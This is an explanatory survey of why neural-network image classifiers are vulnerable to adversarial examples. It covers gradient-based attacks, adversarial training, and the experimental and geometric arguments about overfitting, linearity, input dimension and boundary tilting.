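# Why neural networks have adversarial examples: generalisation, geometry and other explanations

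## Adversarial examples and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class stays the same. The best-studied cases are photographs. A neural network correctly labels a picture of a cat, an attacker shifts the pixels by a few brightness levels out of 255, and the network then labels the picture an ostrich, though a person sees no difference. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the field back to attacks on simpler programs in 2004, when researchers got spam past email filters by editing the messages. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave adversarial examples their name and showed that surprisingly small changes could fool a neural network. Researchers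 have argued about the cause ever since.

Adversarial examples also exist for speech recognisers and malware detectors, but most of the work on their cause concerns images.

### Classifiers and decision boundaries

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns a list of scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, trucks and aeroplanes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so every possible image of this size, including random static, is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions.

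A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons, with the output of each layer serving as the input to the next. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. *A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025) describes training as a search for good weights. Training requires a set of images with their correct labels, called the training set, and a loss function, which gives a large number when the network's scores favour the wrong class and a small one when they favour the right class. The training program calculates the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. In a procedure called gradient descent, it repeatedly calculates this gradient and moves all the weights slightly in the direction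 that lowers the loss. Researchers check the result on a test set of images from the same source that were not used in training.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model switches from one class to another. For a CIFAR-10 network, it is a curved surface in the 3,072-dimensional cube. An image has an adversarial example nearby if the boundary is close to it in at least one of the many directions possible in 3,072 dimensions.

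### How large is a small change?

A perturbation is the change that an attacker adds to the original input. Papers on adversarial examples often measure its size by its L2 or L∞ norm. The L2 norm is the perturbation's straight-line length, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many others change.

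The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ norm of 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. The longest perturbation it allows changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, so its L2 norm is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. By comparison, two points picked at random from the cube are about 22.6 apart, according to a formula used in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). Random points are not photographs, so this comparison is rough.

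Another common limit is an L2 norm of 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to change one pixel value by half its range, which the L∞ limit forbids. If the change is spread evenly over the whole image, each value moves by little more than 2/255. Results under one norm therefore do not automatically hold under the other, and neither norm measures exactly what a person notices.

### How an attack finds the perturbation

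An attack uses gradients, as training does, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, instead of changing the weights to lower it. The attacker calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases.

Under an L∞ limit, the sign of each number is enough to choose a step: raise the pixel values whose gradient is positive and lower the others. The fast gradient sign attack does this once, using the whole allowance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, preferred a repeated version, projected gradient descent. It takes a small step, recalculates the gradient at the new image, steps again, and after every step moves the image back inside the limit if it has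 strayed out. In symbols, with L for the loss, θ for the weights, y for the correct label, α for the step size and Π for the move back inside the limit, each step is

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) ).

The repetition matters because the gradient describes the loss only very close to an image, and its direction can change a short distance away.

### Standard training, adversarial training and robust accuracy

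Standard training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of L(θ, x, y) over the unaltered training examples. This average does not include the points around each x, so a network can reach a very low loss however it classifies them.

Adversarial training puts those points into the objective. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside: find the θ that minimises the average of

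max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all perturbations δ within the limit.

In practice, each round of training attacks the current network to find an approximate worst δ for each training image, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The next round needs new perturbations because the network has changed.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. Researchers cannot test every perturbation, so they run strong attacks, commonly a standard set of four called AutoAttack, and count the images on which all of them fail. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed on some of those images.

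The difference between the two kinds of training is large. Salvatore and colleagues describe a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects figures for 98 robust models from a public leaderboard. On average, they classify 87.49% of unaltered images correctly and have a robust accuracy of 53.44%; the most robust reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. Training can therefore remove much of the fragility, but it somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered images (the best standard models reach 99.5%), and even the most robust of these networks fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack.

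### Four facts to explain

The perturbations are tiny. Changing each pixel value by 3% of its range is enough to reduce a good standard network's accuracy from 94.78% to zero. To a person, a perturbation usually looks like faint static and does not resemble the class it makes the network predict. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, ask why a perturbation that makes a network classify a cat as guacamole is not green and mushy.

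Adversarial examples exist for both training and test inputs. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to distinguish between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and then attacked them. In the median case, the attack succeeded on 91.88% of the training images and 89.96% of the test images. Training a network on a correctly labelled image therefore gave it almost no protection against attacks on that image.

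An adversarial example made for one network often fools another trained separately. How often this transfer happens depends on the networks and the attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that perturbations designed on some CIFAR-10 networks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on others of the same design. Transfer between different designs varies more. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked one network on larger photographs with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The basic repeated attack fooled that network 99.6% of the time, a second network of a related type 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different, only 7.5% of the time. A better attack raised the last two figures to 84.6% and 46.3%. An explanation therefore has to allow for networks having a good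 deal in common, but also for perturbations that work on only one network.

Random noise of the same size rarely causes a misclassification. Sutton and colleagues took the images on which their attack had succeeded and tried 2,000 random perturbations on each, up to twice the size of the adversarial one. At least one of the 2,000 caused an error for 0.02% of the training images and 0.17% of the test images.

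High-dimensional geometry largely explains this last fact. Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and lies a distance ε away. The shortest successful attack is perpendicular to the boundary and has length ε. A random perturbation of length r is spread across all d dimensions, so its component perpendicular to the boundary is typically only about r/√d. Random noise must therefore be roughly √d times longer than the attack to cross the boundary, as *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are exactly flat. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. An attacker with only partial freedom of direction can still do much better than random noise. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), an attacker who can search only a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum.

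Treating the boundary as flat is an approximation. When Sutton and colleagues made their noise up to ten times as long as the attack, about 41% of the images had at least one success in 2,000 tries. A flat boundary at the measured distance would almost never allow that, so either the real boundaries curve or the attack missed a shorter path across. The argument explains why noise seldom crosses a nearby boundary, but it leaves open why the boundary is so near.

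### Three meanings of "a matter of generalisation"

Generalisation is a model's ability to do well on examples it was not trained on. Researchers who call adversarial examples a failure of generalisation can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

One possible explanation is overfitting, where a network does well on training examples but clearly worse on new ones from the same source. An overfitted network has memorised accidental details of its training images, and adversarial perturbations may exploit those details. The gap between training accuracy and ordinary test accuracy measures overfitting directly.

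Another is the robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training examples and on new examples. It matters mainly after adversarial training, when a network may resist attacks on the images it trained on but not on new ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, past a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the robust error on the training images while performance on the test images gets worse. The effect is stronger at a perturbation limit of 8/255 than at 2/255. *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls robust generalisation a persistent challenge and notes that robust learning can need far more labelled data than standard learning. The gap does not measure how robust a network is, since a standard network with 0% robust accuracy on both sets has a gap of zero.

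The remaining meaning is how a learned rule extends to inputs unlike its training data. Researchers commonly assume that real images lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Shamir and colleagues point out that a decision boundary has to be right only where it meets that surface, because training and test images all come from there. Off that surface, the network still classifies inputs, but no label has corrected its answers. Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and followed the gradient until a standard network assigned the image to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence, although it still looked like static to a person. A test set cannot reveal this kind of failure, however large it is, because its images come from the same source as the training images.

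### Rival explanations may answer different questions

There is no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. Serban and colleagues found none that was universally accepted in 2020, and Salvatore and colleagues still saw no consensus in March 2026. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) judged that many hypotheses fail to generalise and that the rest often conflict. Some may only appear to conflict, because the explanations do not all address the same question.

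A theorem about high-dimensional spaces might explain why adversarial examples exist for every classifier that makes some errors, whatever its design or training. But it would not explain why standard training produces networks with a robust accuracy of 0% when other weights would do far better. Trusov and colleagues raise this question about training with an argument from human vision. People classify the perturbed images correctly, so a function that does so exists, and a large enough network could in principle come close to it. The argument establishes that a robust network is possible, but not that training could find one from a limited set of labelled images.

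Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered transfer the most intriguing puzzle. Its cause must be something that separately trained networks share, such as their data, architecture or training method, rather than an accident of a single training run. The fact about random noise is much less useful for choosing between explanations, because almost any account that puts the boundary close to the data predicts it. Overfitting, one of the earliest explanations, is weak because it ties the fault to one particular training set and gives no obvious reason why the images in that set should be vulnerable too.

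## The first experiments: attacks on training images and on test images

If overfitting caused adversarial examples, training images should be harder to attack than new ones, and a network that does equally well on both should have few adversarial examples. Experiments by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 gave evidence against both predictions.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The attacks described so far fix a size limit and look for an error inside it. Szegedy and colleagues did the reverse: they chose the error and looked for the shortest perturbation that causes it. Given an image x with m pixel values and a wrong label l, they wanted the perturbation r that solves

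minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where f gives the network's predicted class. The last condition keeps every pixel value between black and full brightness.

This problem is hard to solve directly. The predicted class stays the same until the image crosses the boundary and then changes all at once, so it gives no hint of which way to go. They therefore solved an easier problem:

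minimise c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here L is the loss measured against the wrong label l, so it falls as the network comes to favour l. The other term is the length of the perturbation multiplied by c. Too high a value of c leaves the image almost unchanged, so the attack fails, while too low a value gives a longer perturbation than the attack needs. The search tries different values of c and minimises the sum each time with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based method. With a neural network, the search can miss the shortest perturbation, so the lengths it finds are upper limits on the distance to the boundary.

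The search succeeded on every image they tried. They used it on small networks that classify handwritten digits, the photograph classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion weights trained on images from YouTube.

### Attacks on training digits

Their most detailed results are for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 values. They measured a perturbation by its root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the average squared change in pixel value. Multiplying this by √784, which is 28, gives the L2 norm.

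For each model, they found the average change needed to bring accuracy on the training set down to 0%.

| Model | Training error | Test error | Change needed for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 neurons | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
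| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Classifier on autoencoder features | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Weight decay penalises large weights and is commonly used to reduce overfitting. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. The classifier in the last row uses the 400 features that an autoencoder has learned.

The network with two layers of 100 neurons classified every training image correctly, but an average change of 0.058, or an L2 norm of about 1.6, was enough to make it misclassify them. Random noise is far less effective. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times as large as the attack, accuracy was still 51%, even though the digits were hard for a person to read.

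The linear models are even stronger evidence against the overfitting explanation. They are too simple to memorise the training set, and two of the three did slightly better on test images than on training images. Every training image still had an adversarial example nearby. Strong weight decay moved the boundary further away, from 0.062 to 0.14, but that model misclassified a fifth of the digits even without an attack.

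Photographs needed much smaller changes per pixel than digits did. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. This is partly because photographs have more pixels. AlexNet's inputs have about 150,000 values, so the L2 norm of the whole perturbation is about 2.5, which is larger than the norm for digits.

### Networks trained on different images

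A perturbation that exploits details memorised from one set of images should have no special effect on a network trained on other images. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained a network with two layers of 100 neurons on each half. This time they attacked test images. The changes needed to reduce accuracy to 0% were 0.062 and 0.058, about the same as the 0.058 for training images in the earlier experiment.

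They then gave the adversarial examples made for the first-half network to the second-half network, which misclassified 5.9% of them. It misclassified 2.1% of the unaltered test images and 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size, so the effect was small. However, a perturbation that only just crosses one network's boundary may easily fall short of another's. When they lengthened the perturbations from 0.06 to 0.1 (an increase of about two-thirds, though they describe it as 40%), the second-half network misclassified 43% of the images, against 2.7% for random noise of that size. The first-half network misclassified 27% of the lengthened examples made for the second-half network.

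The two halves have no images in common, so memorised details of particular images cannot explain these errors. The choice of images still mattered. A network trained on the same half as the network under attack misclassified 98% of the lengthened examples, despite its different layout, with layers of 123 and 456 neurons. The perturbations seem to depend partly on the training sample and partly on something both halves share, which later experiments looked for in the predictive patterns of the data.

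One other result in the paper fits the overfitting explanation better. When Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network, its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%. A network of that size reaches 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training. If training on adversarial examples reduces overfitting, perhaps overfitting causes them. But the improvement appeared only when they also attacked the outputs of the hidden layers, so it is weak evidence about small changes to pixels.

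### Are adversarial examples rare pockets?

These results suggested that almost every image has an adversarial example close to it, yet test sets contain hardly any. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space that are too small for random sampling to find, but so numerous that nearly every image has one nearby. They compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, even though a number picked at random is almost never rational. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

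The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally true. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so a wrong class with a clear lead at one point also leads at every point close enough to it. Each pocket of adversarial examples therefore has some volume, whereas the rational numbers take up no length.

Adversarial examples can be rare without lying in isolated pockets. If the boundary is flat, small random perturbations almost never reach the wrong class, even though that class fills half of the space.

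Recent measurements also suggest that the regions of error are broad. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) describes a search that starts with the direction in which the boundary is closest to a test image, then adds other directions in order of distance. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly, mostly over the first few directions, and varied little in directions between the chosen ones. If the errors lay in a small isolated pocket, a slight turn away from the direction of attack would miss it.

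Szegedy and colleagues also considered whether networks amplify small changes in their input too much. They calculated a Lipschitz bound for each layer of AlexNet, which is a limit on how much the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The bounds for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, so in principle a tiny change in the image could cause an enormous change in the scores. But this product is only an upper limit, so its size does not prove that there are adversarial examples nearby, although a small bound would guarantee that there are none.

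*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of reading-group slides, called this explanation unpersuasive because a Lipschitz constant describes the whole function, not its behaviour near a particular image. The slides also rejected overfitting "in any obvious sense", since the networks did well on new images. They suggested instead that even ten million images leave big gaps in a space with so many dimensions, and that standard training ignores those gaps, so the network is doing what its designers trained it to do.

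### Training and test images compared on the same networks

The MNIST experiments used training images to attack some networks and test images to attack others. Sutton and colleagues used both kinds of image on each network, with one network for each of the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Their attack was simpler than the 2013 search. It calculated the gradient once, tried 256 lengths in that direction, up to an L2 norm of 5, and kept the shortest that changed the network's answer. They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly.

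The table gives their results for three of the 45 tasks, first for training images and then for test images.

| Task | Accuracy | Share attacked successfully | Mean L2 norm of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or cat | 99.40%, 95.20% | 86.74%, 86.08% | 1.19, 1.21 |
| Automobile or horse | 99.91%, 98.80% | 97.17%, 97.17% | 1.50, 1.47 |
| Cat or dog | 99.77%, 82.60% | 99.86%, 99.82% | 0.40, 0.35 |

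The other tasks gave similar results. The largest difference between training and test images in the share of successful attacks was 1.92 percentage points, for birds and cats, and training images were slightly easier to attack in 31 of the 45 tasks. The 45 results in the table by Sutton and colleagues average 90.2% for training images and 89.8% for test images. Their text gives averages of 85.0% and 79.48%, a larger difference, but these do not match the table.

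Leaving out misclassified images made almost no difference to the comparison for aeroplanes and cats. If images that the network misclassified before the attack are counted as successes for the attacker, the success rates are 86.8% for training images and 86.7% for test images. Leaving them out could have made the test images look harder to attack than they are. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that misclassified images are closer to the boundary on average, and a test set has more of them.

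The networks also overfitted to different degrees, with the gap between training and test accuracy ranging from about one percentage point in the automobile-or-horse task to 17 in the cat-or-dog task. Nearly all images could be attacked in both tasks, but the cat-or-dog attacks were much shorter. Across the 45 tasks, shorter attacks tend to go with larger accuracy gaps, more likely because some classes look alike than because of overfitting. Classes that look alike are harder to learn, and the boundary lies closer to both. Overfitting should mainly protect the training images, but in the cat-or-dog task they were only slightly further from the boundary than the test images, at 0.40 against 0.35.

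Two other studies support this. According to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, the boundary moves closer to both training and test images during standard training, even late on, when the network makes few errors on either. If the network were only memorising, the boundary should move away from the training images. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, found that in many cases a network's distance from images to the boundary correlated only weakly with its accuracy on new images. A measure that accounted for the approximate shape of the data manifold was generally a better predictor, so the distance to the nearest error in any direction seems to have little to do with ordinary test accuracy.

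Standard networks are just as fragile on their training images as on test images, so overfitting cannot explain their fragility, although it does matter in adversarial training.

### Large random changes

Random perturbations caused errors more often when they were much longer than the attack. Sutton and colleagues tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to five times as long as the attack, on each image of an aeroplane or cat that they had attacked successfully. At least one perturbation caused an error for 3.9% of the training images and 4.6% of the test images. With perturbations up to ten times as long as the attack, the figures were 29% and 32%.

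Even then, most individual perturbations failed. For one picture of a cat, the attack had an L2 norm of 1.94. Of the 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long, 83 caused an error, although they changed some pixel values by more than the whole range from black to full brightness. For a picture of an aeroplane, 4 of the 2,000 caused an error.

Random changes were even less effective on larger photographs with 150,528 values each. Attacks succeeded on 94.2% of the correctly classified images for one standard network and 97.07% for another. Among those images, only 2.5% for the first network and 1.4% for the second had at least one success in 2,000 random changes, each ten times as long as the attack's change.

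Adding random noise to training images is a common way to reduce overfitting, so Sutton and colleagues tried that too. Changing each pixel value by up to 0.5 during training lowered the bird-or-cat network's test accuracy from 85.20% to 81.50% and raised the share of test images open to attack from 89.96% to 97.98%. But the average length of a successful attack rose from 0.37 to 0.71, so the noise may have given some protection against the smallest perturbations. They suspect that part of this apparent protection is an illusion, because the less accurate network may have misclassified the most vulnerable images, which removes them from the count.

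### A model with two overlapping balls

Sutton and colleagues use a simple geometric model to show how a boundary can separate two classes so well and still pass so close to nearly every image. The model has two solid balls of radius 1 in n-dimensional space, with their centres a distance 2ε apart. If ε is small, the balls overlap almost completely. Each class consists of random points from its own ball. The classifier separates the classes with the plane halfway between the centres.

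With ε = 0.05, this classifier would be wrong about 46% of the time in three dimensions, but it is almost always right in 3,072 dimensions, the number for a CIFAR-10 image. The squares of a point's coordinates, measured from the centre of its ball, add up to at most 1. With so many coordinates, each one is typically only about 1/√n, or 0.018. A typical point is therefore within about 0.018 of its centre in the direction of the boundary, which is 0.05 from the centre, so most points are on the correct side but close to the boundary.

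Sutton and colleagues prove three bounds. The bounds include a number A because the points may be spread unevenly through the ball, with a density up to A times that of an even spread. Each perturbation has length at most δ.

- Error rate on unaltered points: at most ½ A (1 − ε²)^(n/2)
- Share of points with a successful attack: at least 1 − ½ A (1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2)
- Chance of an error after a random perturbation: at most A (1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2)

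For n = 3,072, A = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.15, the error rate is at most 1.07%. All but about one point in ten million can be attacked. A random perturbation causes an error at most 5.5% of the time.

The last figure makes random noise look more effective than it is. If we treat the relevant coordinate as normally distributed, a good approximation in so many dimensions, the error rate is about 0.28% without noise and 0.31% with it, so nearly all the errors after a random perturbation would occur without it. The noise has a length of 0.15, but it typically moves a point only about 0.003 towards or away from the boundary.

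The model's plane is not fitted to any training examples, so it cannot overfit, yet almost every point still has an adversarial example next to it. The score that decides the class changes only as fast as the point moves, so adversarial examples do not require a steep function either. A single gradient calculation finds the best direction of attack, which is the same for every point in a class, so a perturbation that carries one point well past the boundary will very probably work on others.

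A variant of the model shows how a small gap between the classes can make random tests miss a weakness, even though an attacker can cross the gap easily. Each class fills half a ball, with the flat faces towards each other and a gap of 2ε between them. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.15, the chance that a random perturbation changes the answer is less than 1 in 10⁷⁹. If the gap closes, the same normal approximation gives a chance of about 4.7%, however many dimensions there are.

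### What the model assumes

The bounds require each class to spread through its ball in all n dimensions without bunching up too much. In the example above, the bound on random perturbations exceeds 100% once A reaches about 19, which makes it useless. Real images probably bunch together far more than that, especially if they lie near a data manifold. Sutton and colleagues also prove more general versions that allow other distributions and a curved boundary, but these depend on how the data lie relative to the boundary, which is hard to establish for real photographs. Their results are for the L2 norm. A fixed L∞ limit allows perturbations whose L2 norm grows with √n, so the argument about random noise does not carry over directly.

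The model also assumes that the distance between the classes is small. With ε = 0.5, the plane would make almost no errors, and an attack would typically have to move a point by about half the ball's radius. High dimension allows an accurate classifier to have a boundary very close to the data, but in this model it does not force the boundary to be there. Theorems about concentration of measure are attempts to prove the stronger claim that high dimension does force the boundary to be close.

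Unlike photographs, the model has no equivalent of a human viewer, who still sees a cat in a perturbed photograph of a cat. When a perturbation moves a point across the plane, the point ends up closer to the centre of the other ball than to the centre of its own, so the classifier's new answer is reasonable. For evenly filled balls, no other classifier would make fewer errors on unaltered points.

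## A one-step attack: are networks too linear?

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. The 2013 experiments had left the impression that extreme non-linearity was the cause. The linearity argument led to the fast gradient sign attack, which needs only one gradient calculation.

### Many small changes add up

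A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results. The class depends on whether this score, w·x, is above or below a threshold. Suppose an attacker may change each input value by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. This perturbation is ε·sign(w), and it shifts the score by

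w · ε sign(w) = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight.

If ε = 0.01, about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, and m = 0.1, the score shifts by 0.78 for an MNIST digit with 784 values. For a photograph with 150,528 values, it shifts by about 151, or 192 times as much, although no value has changed by more than 0.01. Random noise shifts the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights are about the same size, randomly adding 0.01 to or subtracting it from each value typically shifts the score by about 0.03 for the digit and 0.4 for the photograph.

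The comparison assumes that the average weight stays the same as the number of inputs, n, grows. If weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the photograph's score shifts by only about 11, or 14 times the shift for the digit. If they shrink in proportion to 1/n, the shift does not grow. The formula also leaves out the size of the original score, which the attacker has to overcome.

### The fast gradient sign attack

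Neural networks are not linear overall, but many of their parts nearly are. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself if it is positive. Designers prefer such neurons because they make networks easier to train. If the loss is roughly linear near an image, its gradient takes the place of w, and the most damaging perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

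This is exactly the worst perturbation within the limit for a linear classifier with two classes, but it is an approximation for a network, so its success rate tests the linear argument. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on several models. Two of the rows below are for maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several linear functions.

| Images | Model | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
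|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear, ten classes | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

They also trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% under attack with ε = 0.25.

A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so it is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 figure uses a different scale, on which 0.1 is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values. In their example for GoogLeNet, which classifies larger photographs, an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to change the answer.

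For contrast, they attacked an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to certain stored points. It still misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. They could not get the same benefit from deeper RBF networks, because every version non-linear enough to resist the attack did badly even on its training set. They concluded that models are easy to attack because of the same properties that make them easy to train.

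### Linearity as an explanation of transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained for the same task all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. Different samples of the data give similar linear weights, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights should also align with another's. This would explain why adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Any large enough step in roughly the right direction will cause a misclassification.

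To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave those that fooled it to two other models. A linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and an RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of this difference arose because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. Among the images that the maxout network and the other model both got wrong, the linear classifier chose the maxout network's class 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

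The higher figure for the linear classifier supports their explanation. But the RBF network, which is much less linear, still agreed more than half the time. It also chose the same class as the linear classifier 53.6% of the time, which they took to mean that the RBF network has a strong linear component. The models could also have agreed because they learned similar patterns from the same training data, whether or not they were linear.

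### Does vulnerability grow with the number of pixels?

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the original score, w·x, also grows with the number of inputs. If the weights and pixel values keep their typical sizes, the score grows as fast as the shift the attacker can cause, so the ratio between them stays the same.

They checked this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. They trained a support vector machine on each size. This is a linear classifier fitted to keep its boundary far from the nearest training images. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, perturbations needed an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives average changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per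 pixel, so having 51 times as many pixels barely affected the change needed in each one.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) reached a different result for neural networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Before training, each neuron is usually given random weights with variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers. A typical weight in a neuron with n inputs is therefore proportional to 1/√n, and the largest shift under an L∞ limit of ε is proportional to εn/√n = ε√n. They proved that this growth holds at the start of training for a wide range of ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture.

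They then trained networks with the same number of weights on CIFAR-10 images at the original 32 pixels per side and at 64, 128 and 256, enlarging the images by copying pixels. After training, the sum of the absolute values in the loss gradient still grew with √n, which would make it eight times as large at 256 pixels per side as at 32. Vulnerability also grew, while accuracy on unaltered images did not change. Adversarial training weakened the effect of image size and, when strong enough, removed it.

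Neither method of enlarging images adds much information, so the different results probably come from how the classifiers learn. If each pixel becomes k identical copies, a support vector machine can keep the same scores by giving each copy 1/k of the original weight, and its penalty on large weights favours this solution. With these weights, an attacker under an L∞ limit gains nothing from the extra pixels. A network's initial weights shrink more slowly as the number of pixels grows, and standard training apparently does not correct this.

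Real high-resolution photographs contain extra detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained separate networks on each size. Attacks generally needed smaller changes per pixel at higher resolutions. For one network that classified JPEG-compressed pictures of seeds, the root-mean-square change needed for 90% of attacks to succeed fell from about 1.4 brightness levels at 64 pixels per side to 0.7 at 400. The change per pixel roughly halved, whereas it would have fallen to about a sixth of its original value if the L2 norm of the attack had stayed constant. The paper leaves open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry or from the networks' architecture.

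The trend may not hold for very small images. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that robustness generally fell as images grew, but was also poor for the smallest images under most attacks.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that had 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel of a 100 by 100 image, and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random static in both classes, while the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier, a support vector machine, learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker using the gradient has to turn the whole right half grey to change its answer, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes. Linearity and many inputs are therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples.

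Their own explanation is that the boundary tilts until it lies close to the data. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that all the images lie on a horizontal line, with the two class averages at −1 and +1. A vertical boundary through 0 separates them and is a distance of 1 from each. If the boundary is rotated around 0 until it is only 1° from horizontal, it still crosses the line of images at 0, so it classifies every image in the same way. But each average is now only 0.017 from the boundary, and the shortest attack points almost straight up or down, a direction in which real images do not vary.

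If the images vary slightly in the vertical direction, tilting the boundary changes the class assigned to a few of them. Tanay and Griffin give an example where the vertical variance is a millionth of the horizontal variance. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the class of only 0.2% of the images, but it reduces the distance between the boundary and points on the horizontal line to about a sixth of what it was.

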